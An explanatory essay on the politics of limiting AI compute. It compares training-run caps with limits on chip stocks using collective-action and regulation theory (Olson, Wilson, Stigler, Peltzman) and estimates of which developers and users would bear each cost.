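# Who pays for limits on AI compute: concentrated and diffuse costs in regulatory politics

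## Two ways to limit AI compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the word also covers the hardware used for it. It gives governments one of the few ways to influence AI development in advance. Before a model is trained, an inspector can count the chips and the operations they will perform, but nobody can measure what the model can do until after training.

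A run cap forbids any single training run above a set size. A chip stock limit restricts how many AI chips companies and countries may make, own or link together, or how much data centre capacity they may build. Both hold back the same technology, but the costs of a run cap seem to fall on the handful of companies that train the largest models, while those of a chip stock limit seem to fall on everyone who uses computing power. Which pattern of costs makes a law easier for a government to pass and keep is a political question, but the answer depends on some arithmetic.

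### Chips, clusters and training runs

In a training run, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on a large body of data. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic steps, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as a single multiplication. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it runs on the same kinds of chip.

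AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and its H100 is commonly used as a unit of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. Developers link thousands of chips through fast networks into a cluster to work on one job. The companies that train the largest and most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. Those that own very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers, and Google belongs to both groups.

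Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and a developer owns 10,000 H100s. Each chip can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. The cluster then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a run would reach the cap in 10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With twice as many chips, the run would take half as long but use the same amount of compute, so the cap would apply in the same way.

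*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of such a cluster at roughly 10 megawatts and cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A run that just reaches the cap therefore uses about one in 2,000 of those chips for a month.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has since put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing against a proposed cutoff, so his number is best taken as an advocate's round figure. If it is right, the 10,000 chips in the example would take almost eight years to train one such model, and finishing in a month would take a million chips.

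### Caps and thresholds

Many proposals contain a FLOP figure, usually a compute threshold above which duties such as reporting or audits apply. A developer that crosses a threshold can continue if it pays for compliance, whereas one that reaches a run cap has to stop.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 is an example of a threshold. The framework behind it, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Those developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The government could ask a judge to halt a particular model, but only on evidence of grave and near-term danger. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet*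 (2026), the three leading bills in Congress in December 2026 also rely on evaluation and include a power to block dangerous models. That power depends on what a model can do, so a model of any size could go ahead if it passed its evaluation. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is closer to a cap because it would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is running, though the official summary gives no FLOP figure.

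Licensing falls between the two, since a developer may proceed only with permission. A licence works like a threshold if the regulator nearly always grants it and like a cap if the regulator nearly always refuses. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish strict limits from merely regulated ones in their comparison of eight proposals for international agreements. Four of the eight contain a strict limit on the total FLOP of a run. These limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27, so even people who favour a run cap have not agreed on whom it should bind.

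### Four forms of chip stock limit

A chip stock limit can apply at several points between the factory and the finished data centre.

A limit on production restricts how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a year. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one: the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international "Compute Pause Button". AI chips last only a few years, so a limit equal to the number that wear out each year would keep the world's stock constant, and a lower limit would shrink it.

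A limit on holdings restricts how many chips one owner or one country may have. Draft American export rules of 2026 went some way towards this by setting conditions that grew stricter with the number of chips, though without the ceiling that a true holding limit would have. According to Reuters' account of the document, carried in The Indian Express as *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments, and for 200,000 or more the US government might require investment in American data centres.

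A limit on cluster size is separate from a limit on total chips, because an owner might hold a million chips and still have to keep them in small, unconnected groups. Engineers state the cluster limit in FLOP per second, which is a speed, while a run cap is a total number of FLOP. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's proposal of the same year sets it at 10^20, or about 100,000 H100s. Both plans also cap runs at 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit supports this cap, because a cluster at the lower ceiling would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

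The last form of limit restricts new data centre capacity. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) explains a bill in the US Congress that would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres. Unless the law also forbade it, owners of existing data centres could keep replacing old chips with faster ones, so capacity might rise for years despite the ban.

### What the chips may still do

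On day 29 of the worked example, the run cap stops the run, but the owner keeps all 10,000 chips and loses only one use of them. The owner can still use them to answer customers' requests with existing models, train twelve models a year that each stay just under the cap, or rent the cluster to a drug company. Scher and colleagues base their design on this distinction between hardware and its use. They argue that large-scale training can be prevented either by making sure that nobody has the necessary hardware or by making sure that nobody uses it for that purpose. They prefer the second because it lets people go on using present-day AI. They also discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring of production proves infeasible, and they count the lost value of harmless applications as its drawback.

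A limit on the chip stock restricts harmful and beneficial uses alike, because a chip that is never made can neither train a dangerous model nor run a hospital's diagnostic software. A government could ration the remaining chips and give the hospital priority, but some lower-priority users would then go without, and scarcity would raise the price for anyone who rents computing power.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows how far a limit on use can go without removing any hardware. In its example, a company cuts the share of its compute devoted to research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%, with 51% of the total serving customers. This limits the share of compute that goes to an activity rather than the size of a run, but as with a run cap, the chips stay in service and do other work.

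The distinction between limiting runs and limiting hardware is less clear in practice, because enforcing a run cap requires checks at the chips. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, so the limit on runs becomes a limit on hardware for that owner.

Progress in software could widen the group that a compute cap restricts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to hold capability steady, and monitoring would have to cover proportionally smaller clusters. A cap that at first restricted a few very large companies could end up restricting university laboratories. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training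 methods, but that burdens another group, the researchers.

### Both limits in one treaty text

The idea of a treaty built around a run cap goes back at least to Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written at the AI company Conjecture. Miotti's draft would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require states to regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, with both thresholds reviewed at least once a year. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft would not limit how many they owned.

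MIRI's 2025 draft keeps the ban at 10^24 FLOP but adds much more oversight. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Existing models would remain in use, even those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but further training of them could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

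The hardware rules would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. The threshold of 16 follows from the FLOP limits. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, which include 50% utilisation and a faster number format than the one in the worked example, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the prohibited level.

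The rule on clusters governs where chips are kept and who monitors them, but does not limit their number. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. A true chip stock limit is only optional. The treaty's governing council may limit the yearly production of AI chips so that no country can build up a reserve and then withdraw. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adopts the main elements, a ban on large runs and the tracking and monitoring of chips, but does not list a production limit among them.

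### Who pays, and two tests

A cost is concentrated when it falls on a few payers who each lose a lot, and diffuse when it is spread over many who each lose a little. A $1 billion loss is concentrated if five companies lose $200 million each, and diffuse if 100 million customers each pay $10 more. The economist Mancur Olson and the political scientist James Q. Wilson built theories of politics on this difference.

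How widely a limit on AI compute spreads its costs depends heavily on the numbers in the rule, so run caps don't always concentrate costs and chip stock limits don't always diffuse them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that size by mid-2025, so a cap at that level would reach well beyond the frontier developers. Aguirre's ceiling of about 100,000 H100s per cluster is formally a limit on hardware, but it would affect only the owners of the largest data centres.

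Any limit of either kind can be judged on whether a government enacted it and whether it lasted. To last, a limit must stay in law and keep restricting compute. A legislature can repeal it, but it can also raise a run cap with each new generation of models until the cap no longer restricts anyone, or grant so many exemptions from a chip quota that the quota has little effect. A regulator can also stop enforcing the limit. Some limits are enacted but don't last. For example, the Biden administration issued rules on the worldwide spread of AI chips, and the Trump administration announced that it had rescinded them.

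No government has yet enacted a run cap or a general chip stock limit in its pure form, so nobody can apply the two tests to them directly. International proposals are still concepts or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they rely on monitoring technology that does not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing. The evidence has to come from older controls on pollution and weapons, the computing rules that governments have adopted, and how voters and legislators respond to proposals to restrict data centres. Every comparison has a weak point. For example, county voters who reject a data centre are mostly weighing local noise, water and electricity bills, which are not the costs that a national chip quota would impose.

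## What Olson and Wilson predict

A law meets opposition only if some of the people who lose from it notice the loss and spend money or time fighting it, and each loser may leave that work to the others. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, quote an early example that the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to explain why tariffs pass. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, the winner will work hard for it and the losers will resist weakly. A run cap reverses the example. A few companies would lose a great deal and everyone else would gain a little safety, so by the same reasoning the companies should usually manage to block it.

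### When one payer will fight alone

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed the belief that people with a common interest will act on it as one person acts on a personal interest. His objection concerned collective goods, which are benefits that nobody in a group can withhold from the others once anyone has them. The defeat of a bill is a collective good for everyone who would have had to pay under it. A company that spent nothing to fight the bill avoids the same costs as an equally affected company that led the campaign against it.

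Suppose winning is worth V to the whole group, one member receives a fraction F of this gain, and the effort costs C. That member will alone pay for the effort if F × V exceeds C. Olson gives the example of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. Each owner's F is their share of the taxable property, so the owner of a vast estate may find it worthwhile to lobby while a cottage owner waits for others to do it.

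Some invented figures show how the condition applies to a limit on compute. The limit would cost the companies it restricts $60 billion, and a campaign against it would cost $200 million. If the loss is split equally among five developers, each would lose $12 billion. A single developer would gain from paying for the entire campaign if it raised the chance of defeating the limit by more than about 1.7 percentage points, because 1.7% of $12 billion is roughly $200 million. If the loss is split equally among 10,000 firms, each would lose $6 million, and none would fund the campaign alone even if victory were certain.

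The 10,000 firms could pay for the campaign by contributing $20,000 each. Suppose the campaign would raise the chance of defeating the limit by ten percentage points, and each contribution buys a proportional share of that increase. The full increase is worth $600,000 to each firm, or 30 times its contribution. But a firm's own contribution provides only $60 of that benefit, and the firm receives the rest whether or not it contributes. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore not contribute.

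Small groups also spend less than would be best for them. The campaign is worth its price to the five developers together if it raises the chance of victory by at least a third of a percentage point, but no developer would pay for it alone unless it raised the chance by at least 1.7 points. In Olson's model, a member stops spending when its share of the group's gain from one more dollar falls to a dollar. A member with a one-fifth share therefore stops while an extra dollar would still bring the group five dollars. The member with the most at stake also tends to bear more than its share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

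Olson sorted groups by these incentives. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough to bear the full cost. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice who is contributing, so they may or may not reach a bargain. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the others, so nobody has a reason to respond when someone doesn't contribute. The five developers are a privileged group if the campaign adds more than 1.7 points and an intermediate group if it adds less. The 10,000 equal firms are a latent group.

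This result depends on the firms bearing equal shares of the cost. Suppose instead that one hyperscaler bears a tenth of the $60 billion and 9,999 other firms share the rest. The hyperscaler would lose $6 billion, so the campaign would pay for itself at 3.3 points, and the other firms could benefit without contributing. A cost that looks diffuse when averaged across payers can therefore still provoke opposition as determined as any developer's. The theory cannot predict how unevenly the cost of a chip stock limit would fall, because that depends on chip ownership and spending.

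A latent group acts only if its members receive selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each member contributes. Olson's example is the American Medical Association, which offered doctors technical journals and help against malpractice suits. Doctors joined for these services, and the association's political power was a by-product. Firms that rent computing power may already belong to trade associations that supply statistics, credit references or research. Because such an association is already organised, it could lobby on chip limits with fairly little extra effort. Olson allowed for this case, which weakens the prediction that diffuse payers will stay quiet.

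Olson's evidence came largely from business lobbies. In an index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He inferred that business organises easily because it is divided into many industries, each with only a few firms. These counts are better evidence that such industries form lobbies than that their lobbies win.

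Olson observed that single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general could not hold back progressive taxation or welfare legislation. The business community as a whole is a latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for much of it, drew about half its money from about 5% of its members and failed to stop measures it opposed. On this account, frontier developers should do best in fights over obscure technical clauses, such as how a regulator counts FLOP, and worse if AI becomes a national issue on which trade unions and other large organisations take sides.

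### Are larger groups really weaker?

Critics of Olson accept that each person does less in a larger group, but they dispute whether the group as a whole does less. A hundred people who each make a small effort may achieve more than three who work hard.

Esteban and Ray built a model to work out when this happens. In it, several groups compete over one decision, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each member chooses how much effort to contribute, taking everyone else's contribution as given. Two features of the contest determine whether being larger helps a group.

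One factor is how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. Economists measure this by an elasticity, α, the percentage by which the burden of the next unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. α is zero if the hundredth dollar is no harder to give than the first, and one if doubling a volunteer's hours doubles the burden of the next hour.

The other feature is whether the prize shrinks as more people share it. An extra $1 billion for a health programme is a private prize in this sense, because more recipients mean less for each. A 10% tariff is a public prize for the producers it protects, because each gets the same protection however many there are. Many prizes are a mix of the two, and Esteban and Ray write θ for the part of a member's benefit that does not shrink as the group grows. They prove that a larger group is more likely to win whenever θ is at least 1 − α. If α is above one,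 the larger group is more likely to win any kind of prize.

When two groups compete for a purely private prize of fixed total value, and one has eight times as many members as the other, Esteban and Ray's equations give the larger group a one in nine chance of winning if α is zero. This is Olson's result in an extreme form. At α = 1 the chances are even. At α = 2 the larger group wins two times in three, although each member's share of the prize would be only an eighth as large as in the smaller group.

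The realistic value of α depends on how people lobby. A rich company can give more money with little added strain, so α is low, and Esteban and Ray accept that lobbies of this kind tend to be narrow and small. People with little money give time instead, and each extra hour is harder to spare, so α is higher. Frontier developers therefore fit Olson's theory well. The small users who would pay under a chip stock limit may be a stronger lobby than he thought if they can write to legislators, attend hearings and vote.

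The nature of the prize supports the same conclusion. The worked example held the total loss at $60 billion, so each payer lost less as the number of payers rose. A chip stock limit might instead raise the price of renting computing power by, say, 30%. Each customer would then pay 30% more however many customers there were, and the total loss would grow with their number. Defeating such a limit is therefore a public prize for its payers, the case most favourable to large groups.

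Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost of a collective good rises with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly changes, a larger group should act more often, because it is more likely to contain a critical mass of members with strong interests and ample resources. A campaign against a bill costs about the same whether 100 or 10,000 firms would benefit. Oliver and Marwell's critical mass resembles Olson's privileged group, and the hyperscaler in the example above would provide that critical mass.

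Experiments give some support to the critics. In the laboratory studies behind *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people could still provide a public good as small groups do, even though one person's contribution had almost no effect. But a hundred volunteers in a laboratory are very different from thousands of firms with shareholders, and Esteban and Ray's result is a theorem that needs a measured value of α before it can be applied to a particular lobby.

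### Industry, voters and waste

Olson's theory concerns which groups organise, and the economist George Stigler asked what those groups get from regulators. In his 1971 article, which Carrigan and Coglianese discuss in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then mainly benefits that industry. He mentioned American quotas on imported oil, which raised the country's bill for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. Later writers call this pattern regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler did not use the phrase in the article.

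If Stigler was right, a compute limit that the whole AI industry opposes is unlikely to pass, and a limit that does pass will probably suit some part of the industry. A freeze on new chips could suit companies that already own many, since it would keep newcomers small and raise the rent they can charge for them. Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws aimed at one technology end up favouring established firms, and he would rather have courts apply existing law on fraud, contract and injury. His argument applies best to rules that a large company can satisfy by hiring lawyers. Hiring lawyers would not get a developer past a strict run cap, though the leading developer might still like one that stopped rivals from overtaking it with a larger run.

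Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) added voters to Stigler's account. In the model, a politician wants the largest possible majority, M, where M = n × f − (N − n) × h. Of the N voters, n gain from the policy, and each supports the politician with probability f. The other N − n voters bear the cost, and each opposes the politician with probability h, which rises with the loss. Total opposition is therefore the number of voters who bear the cost multiplied by the probability that each opposes the politician.

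This changes the comparison between concentrated and diffuse costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a policy costs $60 million. If 1,000 people lose $60,000 each and 90% of them oppose the politician, that makes 900 opponents. If a million people lose $60 each and only one in a thousand opposes the politician, that makes 1,000. Spreading a cost reduces the number of opponents only if the share of payers who object falls by a larger factor than the number of payers rises. Olson expects that share to be close to zero when the loss is small, because opposing takes effort. But people who already vote can punish a government for a higher bill with no extra effort.

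In Peltzman's model, a politician tightens a rule until tightening it further would lose more support among payers than it would gain elsewhere, so neither side wins completely. This process might produce a high run cap that restricts developers only a little.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) lists four sources of an AI lobby's strength: the number of votes in the industry and among its suppliers and customers, public sympathy for its message, its money, and the location of its voters. Frontier developers have plenty of money, but their workforces are small and clustered in a few places, while the people who would pay for a stock limit are spread across many electoral districts. Callander adds that an industry's political power grows with its market, so by the time a government learns which rules are needed, the industry may be strong enough to prevent them. He cites the cryptocurrency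 industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. On his account, either kind of limit becomes harder to enact with each year of growth.

Gary Becker also considered how much a policy wastes. In *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he modelled politics as a contest between those who pay for a policy and those who gain from it. Some of what the payers lose may reach nobody, and economists call this loss the deadweight cost. As it grows, the payers lose more for each dollar the gainers receive, so they have more reason to fight the policy. Wasteful policies should therefore lose to efficient ones if the two sides are otherwise equally good at applying pressure.

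Becker's argument counts against the chip stock limit, because users who lose harmless applications under it get nothing in return. A stock limit would probably have to cost more in total than the other limit to prevent the same amount of dangerous training. The worked example assumed that both limits cost $60 billion, which favored the stock limit. Higher rents for scarce chips are not waste in Becker's sense, because they move money from users to owners, but they would give the owners a reason to defend the limit.

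### Wilson's four types of politics

James Q. Wilson thought economists had oversimplified regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' web guide to his 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test capture theory, which he thought was misguided. In the book's last chapter, he argued that the politics of a policy depends on how it distributes both its benefits and its costs.

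| Type of politics | Benefits | Costs | One of Wilson's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, aimed at monopolies in general |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | The labour law of 1935, which unions wanted and employers opposed |
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | Airline regulation, which shielded established airlines while passengers paid |
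| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | The car safety law of 1966, whose first costs fell on car makers |

In client politics, those who benefit organise and those who bear the cost hardly notice. Stigler took this to be normal. In interest-group politics, two organised sides oppose each other and the wider public mostly stays out. In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to form a lobby, and the outcome depends on whether the issue reaches the political agenda, whether people regard it as the government's business, and whether they think the benefit is worth the cost.

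Entrepreneurial politics is the difficult case for Olson's theory, because the opponents are organised and the beneficiaries are not. Wilson argued that a policy entrepreneur, who may be a senator, an official or a campaigner, acts on the beneficiaries' behalf. The entrepreneur uses a scandal or a crisis to arouse people who would never organise for themselves, puts the opponents on the defensive, and ties the proposal to something almost everyone values, such as health. For car safety, the entrepreneur was Ralph Nader, a lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in 1965. General Motors had investigators look into his private life, its president apologised at a Senate hearing, and Congress passed the safety law within the year.

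Nader can fit Olson's theory if the entrepreneur receives a selective incentive, something that other citizens do not get, such as fame, votes or the satisfaction of advancing a cause. The public contributes only its attention, which takes little effort to give but is also easily withdrawn.

Wilson expected trouble once the scandal had left the news. The regulated firms still deal with the agency every week, and it needs their information and cooperation, while the reformers may have moved on to another cause. An agency created in response to public anger can then gradually come to favour the firms it was meant to restrain, unless the statute is precise or watchdog groups keep up the pressure. A run cap has an advantage here, because a figure in a statute leaves an agency less discretion than an instruction to keep AI safe. But the figure must be revised as technology changes, and each revision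 gives developers another chance to argue for a higher one.

Wilson also found that agencies were more fearful than greedy, as DeLong (1982) explains in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book. American drug regulators were more afraid of approving a drug like thalidomide, which caused birth defects, than they were worried about patients who died waiting for a medicine. Agencies feared ridicule nearly as much. The workplace safety agency got into more trouble over a booklet warning farmers about slippery manure than over its important decisions. By analogy, officials who enforced a run cap might become stricter than the law required, because they would be blamed if a run they had allowed caused a disaster. Officials who rationed chips could be mocked whenever they refused chips to a hospital.

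### Where the two limits belong

On the simplest reading, both limits offer the same diffuse benefit, safety, and differ only in who bears the costs. In Wilson's terms, a run cap then falls under entrepreneurial politics because its costs are concentrated, and a chip stock limit falls under majoritarian politics because its costs are diffuse.

DeLong relays an objection that applies strongly to compute limits. The legal scholar Peter Schuck asks what kind of politics follows when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Companies and voters act on the losses they expect, which may differ from the losses they would suffer. If small firms believe that a run cap will raise the price of every AI service, the developers may recruit them as allies even if the belief is false. The type of politics can also change over time, because the costs of a run cap become less concentrated if regulators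 have to lower it as software improves.

Wilson's table applies to changes in policy. Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) describes it as classifying changes by how they disperse or concentrate costs and benefits, and a slide from a Stanford GSB course, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), applies the same test to any proposal. Repealing a law is also a change, and may belong to a different type from enacting it.

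Repealing a run cap would greatly benefit a few developers and return a small share of the risk to everyone else. This is client politics, in which those who gain usually face little resistance. Repealing a chip stock limit would spread both benefits and costs widely, so its politics would remain majoritarian. Exempting one industry or company from a stock limit would be client politics, because the recipient would gain a lot while all other users would face slightly greater scarcity. Exemptions from a stock limit are therefore more likely than outright repeal.

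### Rival predictions

Olson's theory predicts that a chip stock limit will be easier to enact than a run cap if both promise the same benefit at the same total cost. The developers will fight a run cap, but most of those who would pay for a stock limit will not find it worthwhile to resist. It would count against Olson if legislatures had regularly passed strict limits over the organised opposition of a few large payers while rejecting limits with diffuse costs. It would also count against him if thousands of small payers, with no large member and no existing association, had organised to stop a law.

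Peltzman's formula can support the opposite forecast, that a run cap is easier to pass than a stock limit. Five developers have few votes, and a politician may gain by taking on an unpopular industry, whereas a stock limit raises the price of something that millions of people use. It would count against this forecast if a government imposed a broad and visible cost and lost no support, or if a popular limit on a few firms failed because the firms lobbied against it.

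Wilson mainly predicts when laws will pass. Laws that resemble a run cap should pass in bursts, after an accident or a scandal and with a recognisable champion, and fail in between. A stock limit needs a majority willing to bear its costs, so it should depend on a longer-term change in public opinion. If governments have often imposed concentrated costs without a crisis or a champion, such laws don't need the conditions Wilson describes. If a well-known champion still can't get a law passed after several serious incidents, those conditions aren't enough. Stigler's theory would be in doubt if a limit reduced the profits of every large firm in an industry, over their united opposition, and protected none of them from competitors.

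Olson and Wilson together imply that a run cap will erode, because developers have reason to oppose it as long as it costs them money, while the public's attention moves elsewhere. A rule that still constrained a few firms decades after the scandal that prompted it would be evidence against this prediction, provided it still cost those firms money and few voters remembered why it existed.

By the same reasoning, a chip stock limit should last longer, because no small group gains much from repealing it outright. This prediction would be wrong if governments tend to abandon limits with diffuse costs as soon as prices rise, as the voters in Peltzman's model would demand. It would also be wrong if narrow exemptions regularly make such limits ineffective.

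Two other explanations of why rules last depend less on how many people bear the cost. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after enactment, emphasizes whether firms invest expecting a new rule to stay. Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell, who study environmental regulation, expect rules to last where the regulated firms profit from them. On either view, a run cap could last if developers built their businesses around smaller models, and a stock limit could last if the owners of scarce chips came to depend on its protection. If limits with concentrated costs lasted only where those paying received something in return, that would support Oye and Maxwell over a simple reading of Wilson.

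Comparing only enacted laws can be misleading. A measure that passes despite a few determined opponents probably had unusually strong support or rather weak terms, and either would help it survive. If laws with concentrated costs last well, the reason may be that the vulnerable ones never passed. A fair test therefore has to compare limits of similar strictness and include the proposals that failed.

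## Who would bear the cost of each limit

A company that a law restricts can often pass part of the cost to others by raising its prices, cancelling orders or giving up a data centre it was renting. Economists call the way the cost is finally divided its incidence, and those who bear the cost can be quite different from the companies the statute names. Olson's and Wilson's predictions depend on incidence, so the premise that run caps concentrate costs and chip stock limits spread them needs checking against figures on who trains large models and who sells, owns and uses the chips.

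### How many developers a run cap would bind

The research institute Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Of the twelve developers that made them, seven are American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Aramco, the oil company, is Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Epoch put only two above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and marked the figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

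Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP, but it could not rule out that they were over. The count of twelve developers is therefore approximate, and more than a year old.

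Developers have trained larger models since then. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (October 2025) noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26 FLOP but that others would probably do so within a year. Epoch AI had projected ten models above that size by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Those ten models could come from fewer than ten developers, since the twelve developers on the earlier list made nearly three models each. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would probably constrain between five and ten developers today.

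New York should soon have an official list of large frontier developers, because its RAISE Act requires them to register by 1 January 2027. The act defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

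The strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would bind very different numbers of companies. The "Compute Pause Button" plan sets its cap at 10^25 FLOP, which at least twelve developers had passed by 2025. Miotti's and Aguirre's caps of 10^27 would bind only the leading developers, if David Sacks is right about the size of their models. A fixed cap at any of these levels would bind more developers each year. To keep the costs of a run cap concentrated on a few companies, legislators would therefore have to set it near the frontier and keep raising it.

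### What the leading developers would lose

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. The margins of error are wide. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

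At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, OpenAI's whole fleet could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours, and SpaceXAI's could do so in less than five days. These companies have far more hardware than they would need for the largest run such a cap allows.

The five developers use most of their compute for things other than final training runs, however. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. If both patterns still hold, final runs take less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so the part that a run cap restricts directly would be worth less than $12.5 billion. OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' combined compute. If the others spend in proportion, the five together would put less than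 $44 billion a year into final runs.

That figure measures the spending exposed to the cap, and the loss could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because many experiments prepare for a bigger run and would lose their value if the cap blocked that run. It could be smaller because developers would save the money they no longer spent on training, and because part of that money goes toward keeping up with rivals, which wouldn't require larger runs if the cap held everyone back equally.

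A developer with an existing model above the cap might gain. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP, the leading developer already has a model trained with 10^27, and the law lets it keep selling that model, as the MIRI draft would. Rivals could match the model only through better software. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, rivals would need about two years to catch up. During that time, the law would protect the leader from new competitors with equally capable models.

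In practice, followers have often caught up sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 finding that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Followers catch up partly by training larger models, which the cap would eventually prevent them from doing too. Even so, developers just behind the frontier have the most to gain from a run cap, because the leaders could no longer pull away by spending more. The five largest developers might therefore not unite against a cap.

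### Landlords, investors and customers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If a run cap led them to rent less, part of the loss would pass to their cloud providers and then to Nvidia, which sells those providers chips.

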